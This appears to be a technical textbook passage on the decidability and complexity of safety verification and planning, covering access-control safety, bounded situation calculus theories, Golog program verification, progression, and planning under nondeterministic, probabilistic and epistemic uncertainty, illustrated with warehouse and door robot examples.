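A sequence of commands that creates new access is evidence that a system is unsafe, but this puts the problem in NP only if every unsafe system has a short sequence. Tan and colleagues do not prove a bound on the length, though one follows from an assumption they make for their algorithm, that the system can always remove any part of the graph and only adding an edge has conditions. A sequence can then remove everything that might be in the way before adding the edges it needs. This reverses the order in Bylander's easy case, where plans first make facts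 true and then make others false. Safety is harder than that case because there can be exponentially many paths to try.

To prove that it is hard, Tan and colleagues use the problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that connected points differ. They build a graph in which every path from the user to the resource passes through a stage for each point, where it must take a red, green or blue edge. Two edges exclude each other if they give connected points the same color, so a permitted path exists exactly when the network has a valid coloring. The printed commands contain a slip. Each checks for only one excluded edge, so an edge that conflicts with several others could be added through any command whose check passes. Giving each edge a single command that checks for all its conflicts repairs the proof.

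Their algorithm lists every conflict-free set of edges that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, and searches each set for a new path. Its running time is at most a polynomial times 1.45^(n²), where n is the number of users, resources and attributes that could exist. Ordinary rules can bring the running time close to this worst case. If each of a school's 30 users can be only one of teacher, student or staff, the 90 possible edges have 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, subsets, and the algorithm searches 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, of them.

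Most of these combinations differ only in other users' attributes, which can't matter to the user in question unless a rule connects them, because no path passes through a second user. Discarding those edges first would leave three choices instead of 200 trillion. Conflicts among the attributes, which the coloring proof relies on, would remain. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the algorithm on real policies, so it is unclear how often such conflicts make safety hard to check in practice.

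## An agent whose world has no fixed stock of objects

A warehouse robot meets new parcels every day, and nobody can list in advance all the parcels it will handle. On a shared computer, the freedom to create new subjects made it undecidable who could obtain which permission. In the warehouse, however, reachability is decidable if only a few parcels are in the building at any one time, no matter how many pass through over the years.

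### Two sources of undecidability

For the coffee robot, "every vessel is full" was short for three facts, one for each vessel. If there are infinitely many objects, no finite list of facts can replace such a sentence, so the action theory needs full first-order logic. This causes two separate problems.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which first-order sentences follow from which others. So if the initial description can consist of arbitrary first-order sentences, it can be undecidable whether it implies that some parcel is fragile, even in a theory where the robot can take no actions.

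The other problem remains even when the initial situation is fully described. An unlimited supply of objects can serve as unlimited memory, just as the subjects in the access matrix represented the cells of a Turing machine's tape. A search may then keep finding new states forever.

Reachability is still semi-decidable, as it was in the undecidable classes of numeric planning. For each n, regression turns the statement "some history of at most n actions reaches φ" into a first-order sentence about the initial situation. A program can search for proofs of all these sentences in parallel, and it will find one whenever φ is reachable.

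### At most two parcels at a time

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2016), in *Bounded situation calculus action theories*, recover decidability by limiting how many facts can hold at once. They first presented the idea in 2012. An action theory is bounded by b if each fluent holds for at most b tuples of objects in every executable situation. A tuple is a list of objects, such as a parcel and its location. (The formal definition requires fewer than b tuples, but the examples and proofs allow b.)

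In their main example, parcels arrive at a dock, and the robot can move them between locations or ship them from the dock. With a single shelf, the main axioms are as follows, in slightly shortened form, with p and q for parcels and k and l for locations:

```
Poss(arrive(p), s)     ≡ ¬∃l At(p, l, s) ∧ ¬∃q At(q, Dock, s)
Poss(ship(p), s)       ≡ At(p, Dock, s)
Poss(move(p, k, l), s) ≡ IsLoc(l) ∧ ¬∃q At(q, l, s) ∧ At(p, k, s)

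At(p, l, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = arrive(p) ∧ l = Dock)
                   ∨ ∃k a = move(p, k, l)
                   ∨ (At(p, l, s) ∧ a ≠ ship(p) ∧ ¬∃k a = move(p, l, k))
```

IsLoc is true of the dock and the shelf and never changes. The warehouse starts empty, and each location has room for one parcel, so At never holds for more than two pairs and the theory is bounded by 2. The number of states is still infinite, because any of infinitely many parcels can be on the dock.

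Most of these states differ only in the names of the parcels. The axioms name the dock and the shelf but no parcel. Whatever the robot can do when parcel 1 is on the dock, it can also do when parcel 2 is there instead, and the resulting situations again differ only in names. A search therefore needs to continue from only one of them, just as it needed only one situation from each region of clock values. It also needs to try the arrival of only one parcel from outside the building, since that parcel can represent all the others outside.

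Four states remain:

| State | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| empty | arrive → parcel on the dock |
| parcel on the dock | ship → empty; move → parcel on the shelf |
| parcel on the shelf | move → parcel on the dock; arrive → both full |
| both full | ship → parcel on the shelf |

A layered search finds them all within three actions. If the goal is to fill both locations, the plan is [arrive(p1); move(p1, Dock, Shelf); arrive(p2)]. If the hazard is two parcels on the dock at once, the table proves the warehouse safe for every sequence of arrivals, no matter how many different parcels arrive.

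A query can also name a particular parcel. Suppose parcel 17 must never be on the shelf. The search then has to distinguish parcel 17 from the other parcels, so each of the two locations is empty, holds parcel 17 or holds some other parcel. Parcel 17 can't be in both, which leaves 3 · 3 − 1 = 8 states.

The search can give a new arrival the name of a parcel that has left, so it needs only finitely many names. De Giacomo and colleagues prove a general limit of 2b′ + N objects, where b′ is the largest number of objects that one state can involve and N is the largest number of arguments that any action takes. Here b′ is at most 8: four objects for the two pairs in At, two for IsLoc and two for the named locations. Moving a parcel takes three arguments, so the limit is 19. The search uses only four objects: the dock, the shelf and two parcels.

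With finitely many objects there are finitely many states, so the search ends. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for every bounded theory with complete information about the initial situation (Theorem 4), and they extend this to incomplete information (Theorem 19). Because of the bound, there are only finitely many possible initial situations, apart from differences in names, so an algorithm can check each one. This also removes the problem with first-order logic, because the algorithm never has to reason about arbitrary infinite worlds. When the answer is "yes", the plan that works may differ from one initial situation to another.

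The same argument applies to the access matrix. If a computer never has more than a fixed number of accounts and files at once, it is decidable whether a right can leak, even if accounts are created and deleted forever as staff join and leave.

### What the theorem covers, and at what cost

The decidability theorem applies to far more than reachability. It covers a version of the μ-calculus, a language for defining sets of situations step by step. For example, the formula

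μZ. φ ∨ ⟨−⟩Z

describes the smallest set Z that contains every situation in which φ holds and every situation from which some action leads into Z. These are exactly the situations from which φ is reachable. Other formulas express that φ will happen whatever actions occur, or that it always remains possible. One of the properties that De Giacomo and colleagues check is that the robot can empty the warehouse from every situation it can get into. The table confirms this, since each of the four states has a path back to "empty".

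A formula can also refer to the same parcel at different times, for instance to state that any parcel in the warehouse can stay there until the robot ships it. To support this, De Giacomo and colleagues merge states more cautiously than plain reachability requires. When their procedure compares a new state with the stored ones, it may rename only parcels that have just arrived. This makes no difference with one shelf, but with two, the robot can use the dock to swap two parcels, and the procedure stores the arrangements before and after the swap as separate states.

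A formula can keep referring to a parcel only while that parcel remains in the warehouse. Without this restriction, a formula could require the robot to handle three different parcels one after another. That formula would be true of the warehouse but false in an abstraction with only two parcel names. Adding names doesn't help, because however many the abstraction has, a longer formula could require more parcels.

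Extra fluents can get around part of this restriction. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest "registers", each of which stores one tuple for as long as necessary. Suppose the hazard is that a parcel comes back after it has left. The engineer adds an action that copies any parcel in the warehouse into a register, and a fluent that becomes true when the robot ships the parcel in the register. A formula about a single situation can now express the hazard by saying that this fluent is true and the parcel in the register is in the warehouse. The hazard is reachable because the axioms allow parcel 17 to arrive twice.

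Detecting that a parcel has returned is easier than preventing its return. An axiom that excludes every previously seen parcel requires a record of all of them. That record can grow without bound, so the theorem no longer applies.

Verifying these properties is EXPTIME-complete when the initial information is complete and fluents have a limited number of arguments. An algorithm can do it in at most exponential time in b (Theorem 20), and some problems require exponential time (Theorem 21). The proof of Theorem 21 uses a Turing machine in which some states accept if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and other states accept only if every next step does. The corresponding formula mixes "some action" with "every action", so the proof does not show that plain reachability is this hard. Plain reachability needs only polynomial memory, since each state has a short description and the halving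 method stores few states at a time.

### Where a bound comes from

Many relations have a natural capacity, such as those recording the passengers on a plane or the cars in a car park. A theory also stays within its initial bound if no action adds more tuples to a fluent than it removes, as when each new site in a menu of favourite websites replaces an old one.

An engineer can also impose a bound by blocking every action that would exceed it. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a phone can't take another photo when its memory is full. They warn that blocking can lead to dead ends unless some action removes facts, as deleting a photo does. A safety verifier also has to check that the real system enforces the limit. If the actual phone keeps storing photos past the limit, a proof about the bounded theory doesn't cover what happens next.

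The third suggestion is to let facts expire after a fixed number of actions unless the robot refreshes them, for example by looking again. If the robot last saw a box 50 actions ago, it may no longer assume that the box is still there. Such a theory describes what the robot remembers rather than where the box is, so proving that the robot never remembers two boxes in a doorway doesn't prove that the doorway never contains two boxes.

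An algorithm can check whether a theory is bounded by a given b, provided that the initial situation is within the bound (Theorem 22). De Giacomo and colleagues construct a copy of the theory that stops as soon as some possible action would exceed b. The copy is bounded by construction, so the decidability theorem applies to it, whereas applying the theorem to the original would assume the bound being checked. The original is bounded by b exactly if the copy never reaches the point where it stops, so the check is itself a reachability query.

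But the engineer has to supply b, because trying b = 1, 2, 3 and so on never ends if the theory has no bound. The condition on the initial situation also matters, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order description of that situation is bounded (Theorem 23).

### Programs with a fixed list of objects

Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, put no limit on the number of facts and restrict the agent's program instead. Their robot runs a Golog program that never ends, collecting dirty dishes from offices and bringing them to the kitchen while people keep reporting more.

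The algorithm attaches a formula to each point in the program and updates these formulas until they stop changing. It may not finish, either because it cannot determine whether two formulas are equivalent or because the formulas never stop changing.

To make equivalence decidable, Claßen and colleagues allow only two variables, x and y, and fluents with at most two arguments. A formula can reuse the variables, so the fragment can express more than one might expect. For example, this formula states that three steps along a relation R are possible:

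∃x∃y (R(x, y) ∧ ∃x (R(y, x) ∧ ∃y R(x, y)))

The fragment can't express that R is transitive, because that requires three variables. Equivalence remains decidable if the fragment is extended with counting, as in "the robot carries at most three dishes". Later work uses this larger fragment.

Two restrictions make the formulas stop changing. First, actions may have only local effects, so an action changes facts only about the objects it names. Locking a door is local because the action names the door, but exploding a bomb is not, because it kills everyone nearby without naming them. Second, the program may choose objects only from a fixed list, such as two dishes and two rooms. The program then contains finitely many concrete actions, and because their effects are local, only finitely many facts can ever change. The world may still contain infinitely many other objects, and the initial description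 can leave much about them open.

Claßen and colleagues also allow some non-local effects, if their conditions mention only facts that never change. For example, an explosion may break every fragile object, as long as no object can become fragile or stop being fragile.

Dropping either the restriction on effects or the one on choice makes verification undecidable again. Both proofs use objects as the cells of a Turing machine's tape, with a fixed relation that records which cells are next to each other:

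- **Free choice of objects.** Each machine step is an action that names the current cell and the next one. Its effects are local, but the program can choose the next cell from an unlimited supply.
- **Non-local effects.** The step is now an action without arguments, so the program has nothing to choose. The successor state axiom finds the next cell by itself, because the head moves to whichever cell is next to its current position.

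The second proof relies on a circular effect, since the head's new position depends on its old one. Zarrieß and Claßen showed in 2016 that verification is decidable if the fluents have no such circular dependencies. These acyclic theories can still describe the bomb example, because who dies depends on who is close, but not the reverse.

An engineer can check these restrictions by reading the axioms and the program. Claßen and colleagues count this as an advantage over bounded theories, because whether a theory is bounded is undecidable in general. The 2016 check partly removes this disadvantage, but it works only for a given bound b and a bounded initial situation.

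*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2025) uses acyclic theories for a harder problem, in which the environment controls some of the actions. Its algorithm looks for a policy that completes the program and achieves a temporal goal whatever the environment does, assuming the environment eventually stops acting. The algorithm always terminates and finds such a policy if one exists, provided the theory is acyclic, its formulas use two variables with counting, and the program names all its objects.

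In one test, a robot moves boxes between two shelves. Each box contains an unknown number of objects, and nobody knows which are fragile. The robot chooses whether to add bubble wrap to a box, and the environment controls whether the robot drops it. A dropped box without bubble wrap has all its fragile objects broken. The goal is to get everything in the first box to the other shelf unbroken. The program has names for the boxes but not for their contents, so a policy has to work for any number of objects inside.

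With one box, the algorithm found a policy in 11.8 seconds, using a graph of 162 states. With two boxes, the graph had 7,584 states and the search took about 3.7 hours (13,329 seconds). With three, it exceeded the four-hour limit. The program treats every order of handling the boxes as a separate case, much as the tools in the cellar example did with the fuses. It can therefore name only a very small number of boxes, although there is no limit on the number of objects inside them.

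### Free choice under a bound

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues prove in *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories* that verification is decidable for ConGolog programs over bounded theories, even if a program can pick any object from the infinite domain. The program can't use these objects to simulate a Turing machine's unlimited tape, because only a bounded number of cells can hold a symbol at once.

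The program itself could grow. In the usual semantics, the program that remains after choosing parcel 17 mentions that parcel, so infinitely many parcels lead to infinitely many remaining programs. De Giacomo and colleagues keep the chosen objects in a separate list, with one place for each choice in the program, so the program text has only finitely many possible remainders. They exclude recursive procedures, which need a stack of unlimited height, and a construct that can start any number of copies of a program in parallel.

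The printed search procedure mistakenly merges two configurations if they have the same remaining program and their fluents match up to renaming, without comparing the chosen objects. Suppose the program picks a parcel in the warehouse, scans it and then ships it, and scanning changes no fluent. One parcel is on the dock and one is on the shelf, and the robot can ship only the one on the dock. After the scan, the configurations for the two choices have the same fluents and the same remaining program, so a search that merges them can miss the plan. Including the chosen objects in the comparison fixes this, and the number of configurations stays finite.

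### Bringing the description up to date

A robot that has worked for months has a long history, and regression has to go back through all of it to answer each new question. The alternative is progression, which replaces the description of the initial situation with a description of the current one.

Progression has to discard information that is no longer valid. Suppose the robot knows only that the gate is open or the alarm is on, and then closes the gate. If it simply added "the gate is closed" to what it knew, it would wrongly conclude that the alarm is on. The old statement was about the gate before the robot closed it. If the gate was open then, the alarm may be on or off, and if it was already closed, the alarm is on. The robot doesn't know which case holds, so the new description is only that the gate is closed.

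Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter showed in 1997 that first-order logic can't always express the new description. Researchers have since found classes of actions for which it can. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, work out how large the new description becomes. Let n be the size of the old description and m the size of the successor state axioms:

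| Actions | Size after one action |
|---|---|
| local-effect | O(2^c · (n + m)) |
| normal | O(2^c · (n + m)²) |
| acyclic | O(2^(c+d) · (n + m)) |

Here c is the number of individual facts that the action can change through local effects, and each of them doubles the number of cases, as the gate did. The number d is the length of the longest chain of dependencies between fluents. Normal actions can have non-local effects, but these may depend only on fluents that the action changes locally or not at all. For normal and acyclic actions, the old description must also have a particular form. If the set of fluents and actions is fixed, c and d are bounded by constants, so the size grows linearly for local-effect and acyclic actions and quadratically for normal ones.

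Claßen and Liu also prove that progression preserves two decidable forms of description. If the old description and the relevant axioms use only two variables, the new description needs only two as well. Descriptions that consist of universal statements about objects and constants also keep their form. The robot can therefore still answer questions after the update, although for both forms every known algorithm takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

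These bounds are for a single action, so they don't rule out exponential growth over a long history. A description that doubled with every action would be about a million times as large after twenty. Progression also follows only one history. To decide reachability, a search must detect when different histories lead to equivalent descriptions, and there may be infinitely many nonequivalent descriptions.

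### Accepting only what is easy to prove

Someone who needs the full first-order language can keep it and give up completeness instead. In systems of limited belief, a program accepts only the conclusions it can derive within a fixed limit on effort. A common measure of effort is the number of times the program splits the problem into cases.

Suppose the robot knows that a parcel is heavy or fragile, that heavy parcels need the cart, and that fragile parcels do too. Without splitting into cases, it cannot conclude that this parcel needs the cart, because it doesn't know which rule applies. With one split, it considers the case where the parcel is heavy and the case where it is not heavy and must therefore be fragile. Both cases require the cart, so the robot can conclude that the parcel needs it. Allowing more splits lets the robot draw more conclusions, and every conclusion is correct however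 many splits are allowed.

Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque developed a version of the situation calculus with limited belief in 2014. Claßen and Liu describe its reasoning as decidable but incomplete. Each check therefore terminates, but there are still infinitely many objects and histories, so a search can run forever unless something else limits it.

A planner can use limited belief. It accepts an action only if it can prove that the action is possible, and a plan only if it can prove that the goal holds at the end. Every plan it returns works, but it misses plans whose proofs need too many case splits.

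A safety verifier that did the same could miss a hazard because it failed to prove that the hazard was there. It must instead treat an action as possible unless it can prove otherwise, and a situation as hazardous unless it can prove that the hazard is absent. The search then over-approximates what is reachable, which can cause false alarms, and more splits can remove some of them.

The restrictions on facts and objects have different costs:

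| Restriction | What a planner can miss | What a safety verifier can miss |
|---|---|---|
| at most b tuples per fluent | plans that exceed the bound | hazards beyond the bound, if the real system can exceed it |
| program names all its objects | plans that use other objects | hazards from actions on other objects |
| limited belief, with the burden of proof as above | plans that are too hard to prove | no hazards, but some proofs of safety |

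A planner can often recover from a restriction that is too tight. If a new box arrives, the engineer can add it to the program's list and run the planner again. Safety verification cannot rely on this fix, because the hazard may involve the first unlisted box.

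## Uncertain outcomes and limited knowledge

Most of the actions so far had one definite outcome, so a history that reached the goal was also a plan the robot could carry out. But when a robot pushes a door, the door may stick. A history then depends on luck as well as on the robot's decisions, so finding one that reaches the goal shows only that reaching the goal is possible.

### Four questions about one door

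Suppose a robot in the hall has to get into the laboratory. Its world has five states. In four of them, the robot is in the hall and the door is closed, stuck, open or broken. In the fifth, the robot is in the laboratory. The door is closed at the start, and if it breaks, it never opens again.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | push | Open or Stuck |
| Closed | ram | Open or Broken |
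| Stuck | crank | Open |
| Stuck | shake | Open or Stuck |
| Open | enter | Lab |

The robot can also wait in any state, which changes nothing.

The situation calculus can describe this door if the engineer splits each uncertain action by outcome, for example into "push and open" and "push and get stuck". But the formula ∃s (Exec(s) ∧ φ(s)) then lets the search choose the outcomes as freely as the actions. To keep the two apart, planners replace the single history with a policy, which is a rule that selects the next action from the states seen so far. A policy π has many executions e, one for each way the outcomes can turn out. With G for the goal and H for the hazard, there are now four questions:

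| Question | Formula | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the goal happen? | ∃π ∃e: e reaches G | ∀π ∀e: e never reaches G |
| Can the robot guarantee the goal? | ∃π ∀e: e reaches G | ∀π ∃e: e never reaches G |
| Can the hazard happen? | ∃π ∃e: e reaches H | ∀π ∀e: e never reaches H |
| Can the robot guarantee to avoid the hazard? | ∃π ∀e: e never reaches H | ∀π ∃e: e reaches H |

If G is the laboratory and H is the broken door, all four answers are "yes". The robot is guaranteed to get in if it pushes, cranks if the door sticks, and then enters. It can break the door by ramming it, and it can avoid breaking it by never ramming. Since all four answers can be "yes" at once, no two of these questions are negations of each other.

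A proof of safety in the sense of the earlier sections shows that the hazard cannot happen, whatever the robot does. Showing that the robot can avoid the hazard is weaker, because the result holds only if the robot follows a suitable policy. An engineer who relies on it must also check that the real controller follows that policy.

In the first example, the operator's goal and the safety officer's hazard were the same formula. Asking whether the goal can happen is still the same as asking whether the hazard can happen, but guaranteeing the goal and guaranteeing that the hazard is avoided are separate questions. The robot can guarantee that it enters the laboratory or, by waiting, that it stays out. A robot whose only action is to toss a coin can't guarantee that the next toss will be heads, or that it won't be.

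It is easier to see when the two guarantees fail if we imagine an opponent choosing the outcomes. The robot cannot guarantee reaching the goal if and only if the opponent can keep it away forever, and it cannot guarantee avoiding the hazard if and only if the opponent can force it there. This holds for finite worlds in which both sides always see the current state.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

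Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification*, define them as follows:

- A policy is a **weak plan** if at least one of its executions reaches the goal.
- It is a **strong plan** if there is a number N such that every execution reaches the goal within N steps.
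- It is a **strong cyclic plan** if every execution that has not yet reached the goal has some continuation that does.

Ramming the door and then entering is a weak plan. Pushing the door, cranking if necessary, and then entering is a strong plan. Pushing the door, shaking it until it opens if it is stuck, and then entering is a strong cyclic plan. It is not a strong plan because the door can stay stuck through any number of shakes.

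In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2011) looked for further degrees between weak and strong by letting a hostile and a friendly player take turns picking the outcomes. A strong plan succeeds even if the hostile player picks every outcome, while a weak plan succeeds if the friendly player picks them all. A strong cyclic plan succeeds even if the hostile player picks any finite number of outcomes, provided the friendly player picks the rest. They proved that these are the only three degrees when the goal is to reach some state, because longer sequences of turns add nothing new. For goals that concern whole executions, such as rebuilding a tower whenever it falls, there are eight degrees.

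Strong cyclic plans assume fairness, an assumption that *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) makes explicit. If the robot keeps shaking the door, each possible outcome must eventually occur. This is reasonable for a door that comes loose on about half of all attempts, but shaking will never open a door whose hinges have rusted solid. A model that lists "Open or Stuck" as the outcomes for every door does not distinguish these cases, so its strong cyclic plan would keep the robot shaking a rusted door forever.

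### Working backwards from the goal

Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, gave an algorithm that finds a strong plan whenever one exists. It starts with the set of goal states. In each round, it adds every state in which some possible action has all its outcomes in the current set, and it records that action. It stops when the set contains the initial state or when a round adds nothing. On the robot's door, it runs as follows:

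| Round | State added | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lab | none |
| 1 | Open | enter |
| 2 | Stuck | crank |
| 3 | Closed | push |

In round 2, the algorithm cannot add Closed, because pushing may lead to Stuck, which is not yet in the set. It adds Stuck, because using the crank always leads to a state in the set. Shaking alone would not have justified adding Stuck, since it may leave the door stuck. In round 3, both outcomes of pushing are in the set, so the algorithm adds Closed and stops. It never selects ramming, which may lead to Broken, a state that never enters the set. The recorded actions form the policy, which gets the robot into the laboratory in two actions if the push succeeds and in three if the door sticks.

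The algorithm is sound because every recorded action leads only to states that entered the set in earlier rounds. A robot that starts from a state added in round i therefore reaches the goal after at most i actions, whatever the outcomes.

It terminates for the same reason as the layered search, because every round except the last adds a state.

The algorithm is complete. If it stops without adding the initial state, every action in that state has at least one outcome outside the set, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the state. The opponent can pick that outcome, and the same reasoning applies there. The execution can therefore stay outside the set forever and never reach the goal, so no policy guarantees success, however much of the history it uses. A similar argument shows that the plan found minimizes the worst-case number of steps.

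An implementation has to exclude impossible actions. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2011) defines the states to add as those where all outcomes of some action lie in the set. In the state Broken, "enter" has no outcomes, so the condition holds trivially, and a literal reading would add Broken in round 1. The definition in Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture *Principles of AI Planning* (2013) avoids this by also requiring at least one outcome in the set.

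The same method decides whether the robot can avoid a hazard if the robot and the opponent swap roles. The algorithm starts with the hazardous states and adds every state in which every possible action could lead into the set. For the door, it starts with Broken and adds nothing, because the robot can wait in every other state. If ramming were the robot's only action, the algorithm would add Closed.

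Nebel and Mattmüller estimate that planners can store at most about 10⁸ or 10⁹ states individually, so planners such as MBP, by Cimatti and colleagues, represent sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Even so, uncertainty makes planning harder in the worst case, since deciding whether a strong plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, while planning without uncertainty is PSPACE-complete.

### When no strong plan exists

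Without the crank, the algorithm stops after round 1 with only Lab and Open in its set. A variant for strong cyclic plans, from *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, 1998), then provisionally accepts pushing, ramming and shaking, which might lead into the set but are not guaranteed to. It discards any of these actions that might also lead outside both the set and the provisional states. This removes ramming, which can lead to Broken. Pushing and shaking remain, and together they form the plan of shaking the door until it opens. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) describes an algorithm that always returns a strong cyclic plan if one exists and otherwise stops with failure.

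Some worlds have neither kind of plan. Jensen and Veloso modelled a power plant with four heat exchangers and four turbines, any number of which can fail at any time. If all the exchangers or all the turbines fail, the reactor overheats, and no control action can prevent this. Their "optimistic" algorithm adds a state to the set if some action there has at least one outcome already in the set. For a plant with 2²⁴ states, it took 0.92 seconds to find a policy that restores normal operation in one step if nothing else fails in the meantime. Such a policy is useful in an emergency, but finding one does not show that the plant is safe.

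A plan that guarantees success can also be unattractive. In another of their examples, the strong plan always takes n steps, while a strong cyclic plan may take only one step but could go on forever. The algorithm for strong cyclic plans returns the n-step plan because it gives priority to strong plans and doesn't account for how likely each outcome is.

Beutner and Finkbeiner use plans as proofs of safety, whereas the plans discussed so far have been counterexamples to safety claims. One of their requirements for a system with secrets is that every execution has a counterpart that uses a dummy secret and looks the same from outside. In their planning problem, uncertain outcomes determine the original execution, and the planner controls the counterpart. The requirement holds if a policy can keep the two looking the same whatever the original execution does. If no such policy exists, the requirement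 may still hold, because the planner sees only the past of the original execution, whereas the requirement allows the choice of counterpart to depend on that execution's future.

### The best chance of getting in

If the engineer knows how likely each outcome is, the model becomes a Markov decision process. The robot chooses the actions, and each action gives every possible next state a fixed probability. Suppose the crank is gone and shaking can now break the door:

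| Action | Open | Stuck | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ram | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| shake | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the laboratory from state s under any policy. Batz, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *PrIC3*, use the standard characterization of these values. V is 1 in the target states, and in every other state

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

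where the sum runs over the next states s′. Starting with V = 0 outside the target and applying the equation repeatedly gives the best chance within a given number of actions:

| Actions allowed | Open | Stuck | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.828 |
| no limit | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

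The last row follows from the equations. In Stuck, shaking gives V = 1/2 + V/4, so V = 2/3. In Closed, pushing gives 1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 5/6, which is better than the 3/4 from ramming. With only two actions allowed, ramming is the better choice.

The equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest. In Broken, the robot can only wait, so the equation there is V = V, which holds for any number. Setting V to 1 in every state satisfies all the equations, although a broken door never opens.

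The highest probability of breaking the door is 1/4, which the robot reaches by ramming. The 1/4 and the 5/6 do not add up to 1 because they come from different policies. The policy with the best chance of getting in breaks the door with probability 1/6.

We can also express the earlier questions in terms of these probabilities. In a finite world, reaching the goal is possible if its highest probability is above 0, and a strong cyclic plan exists if that probability is 1. The robot can avoid the hazard if the hazard's lowest probability is 0.

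For a hazard, the engineer now asks whether its highest probability is at most some threshold. A single history may not be enough to refute a claim that it is. Suppose the robot never rams, and someone claims that it breaks the door with a probability of at most 15 per cent. The shortest history in which the door breaks, a push that sticks followed by one bad shake, has probability 1/8. A second history, with one more shake, has probability 1/32. Their combined probability is 15.6 per cent, which disproves the claim, though neither history does so alone.

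The counterpart of an inductive invariant assigns each state a number instead of marking it as inside or outside a set. Suppose the numbers are 1 for Broken, 0.4 for Stuck, 0.2 for Closed and 0 for the rest. Then the expected number after any action except ramming is never higher than the number before it. In Stuck, for instance, shaking gives 1/4 + 1/4 · 0.4 = 0.35, which is below the current 0.4. Batz and colleagues show that such numbers are upper bounds on the true probabilities, so from Closed this robot has at most a 20 per cent chance of breaking the door. Their algorithm adapts IC3 to search for these numbers. Linear programming can find the exact values in time polynomial in the number of states.

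Most of this depends on the robot seeing which state it is in. If it sees only part of the state, the best action depends on how probable the robot considers each hidden state to be, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values even in a world with five states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof works even for a robot that observes nothing and must fix its actions in advance. The robot's actions encode a claimed run of a two-counter machine, and random checks of the run make success likely only if the machine halts. The best success probability can be close to 1 if the machine halts and close to 0 if it doesn't, so no algorithm can even roughly estimate it in general.

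The problem is still semi-decidable, since a plan that beats the threshold does so after finitely many actions. It becomes decidable if the robot must succeed with probability exactly 1, because the answer then depends only on which states are possible, not on the exact probabilities. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that it is again undecidable whether plans can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

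### One description, two possible worlds

The robot may also be uncertain about the initial situation. Even if each action has a definite outcome, the action theory D is consistent with several worlds, called its models, and the robot doesn't know which one it is in.

Suppose a keypad has a red and a green button. One of them opens the door, and the other disables the keypad for good if the door is still closed. D says only that exactly one button is the right one, so it has two models. In the first, the history [red] opens the door, and in the second, [green] does. An executable situation with an open door exists in both, so

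D ⊨ ∃s (Exec(s) ∧ Open(s)).

The goal is reachable by the definition of reachability, and each model has a plan that opens the door. But no single plan works in both models, because the first button pressed determines the outcome and each button is wrong in one of them. If the wrong button did no harm, [red; green] would work in both. Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Model Checking*, look for this kind of plan, a fixed sequence that achieves the goal from every possible initial state and under every possible outcome. A robot that can read a label on the keypad doesn't need such a plan, because it can read the label and then press the right button.

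For hazards, the danger lies in a failed proof. Suppose the laboratory may contain toxic gas, and D does not mention whether it does. In a model with gas, a robot that opens the door releases it. In a model without gas, no history does. D therefore doesn't entail that a release is reachable, and even a perfect theorem prover will find no proof that it is. But D doesn't entail that a release is unreachable either. A safety officer needs a proof of

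D ⊨ ¬∃s (Exec(s) ∧ H(s)),

which covers every model, and must treat the hazard as possible until one exists.

Incomplete information makes planning much harder, but it hardly affects this kind of safety check. A layered search can check whether the hazard is reachable in some model by putting all possible initial states into layer 0 and proceeding as before. A planner that looks for one sequence of actions that works in every model has to search through sets of states, because it must track every state the robot could be in after each action. Four facts allow 16 states but 65,535 non-empty sets of states. In terms of the number of facts, the safety check remains PSPACE-complete, while finding a sequence that works for every initial state is EXPSPACE-complete. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that if the robot can make some observations along the way, finding a plan that is certain to succeed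 is 2-EXPTIME-complete.

### Plans about what others know

When several agents are involved, a goal can be about what they know. A robot's goal might be for a guard to know that a door is locked without an intruder learning it. In epistemic planning, preconditions and goals can contain such statements, including nested ones such as "the guard knows that the robot knows the code". *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines the plan existence problem as deciding whether some history of executable actions satisfies the goal, so this is also a reachability problem.

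A state in this setting consists of possible worlds, one of which is the actual one, and links from each world to the worlds each agent considers possible there. An agent knows that a statement is true if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose the door is locked and neither the robot nor the guard knows this. The state then has two worlds, "locked" (the actual one) and "unlocked", and both agents consider both possible.

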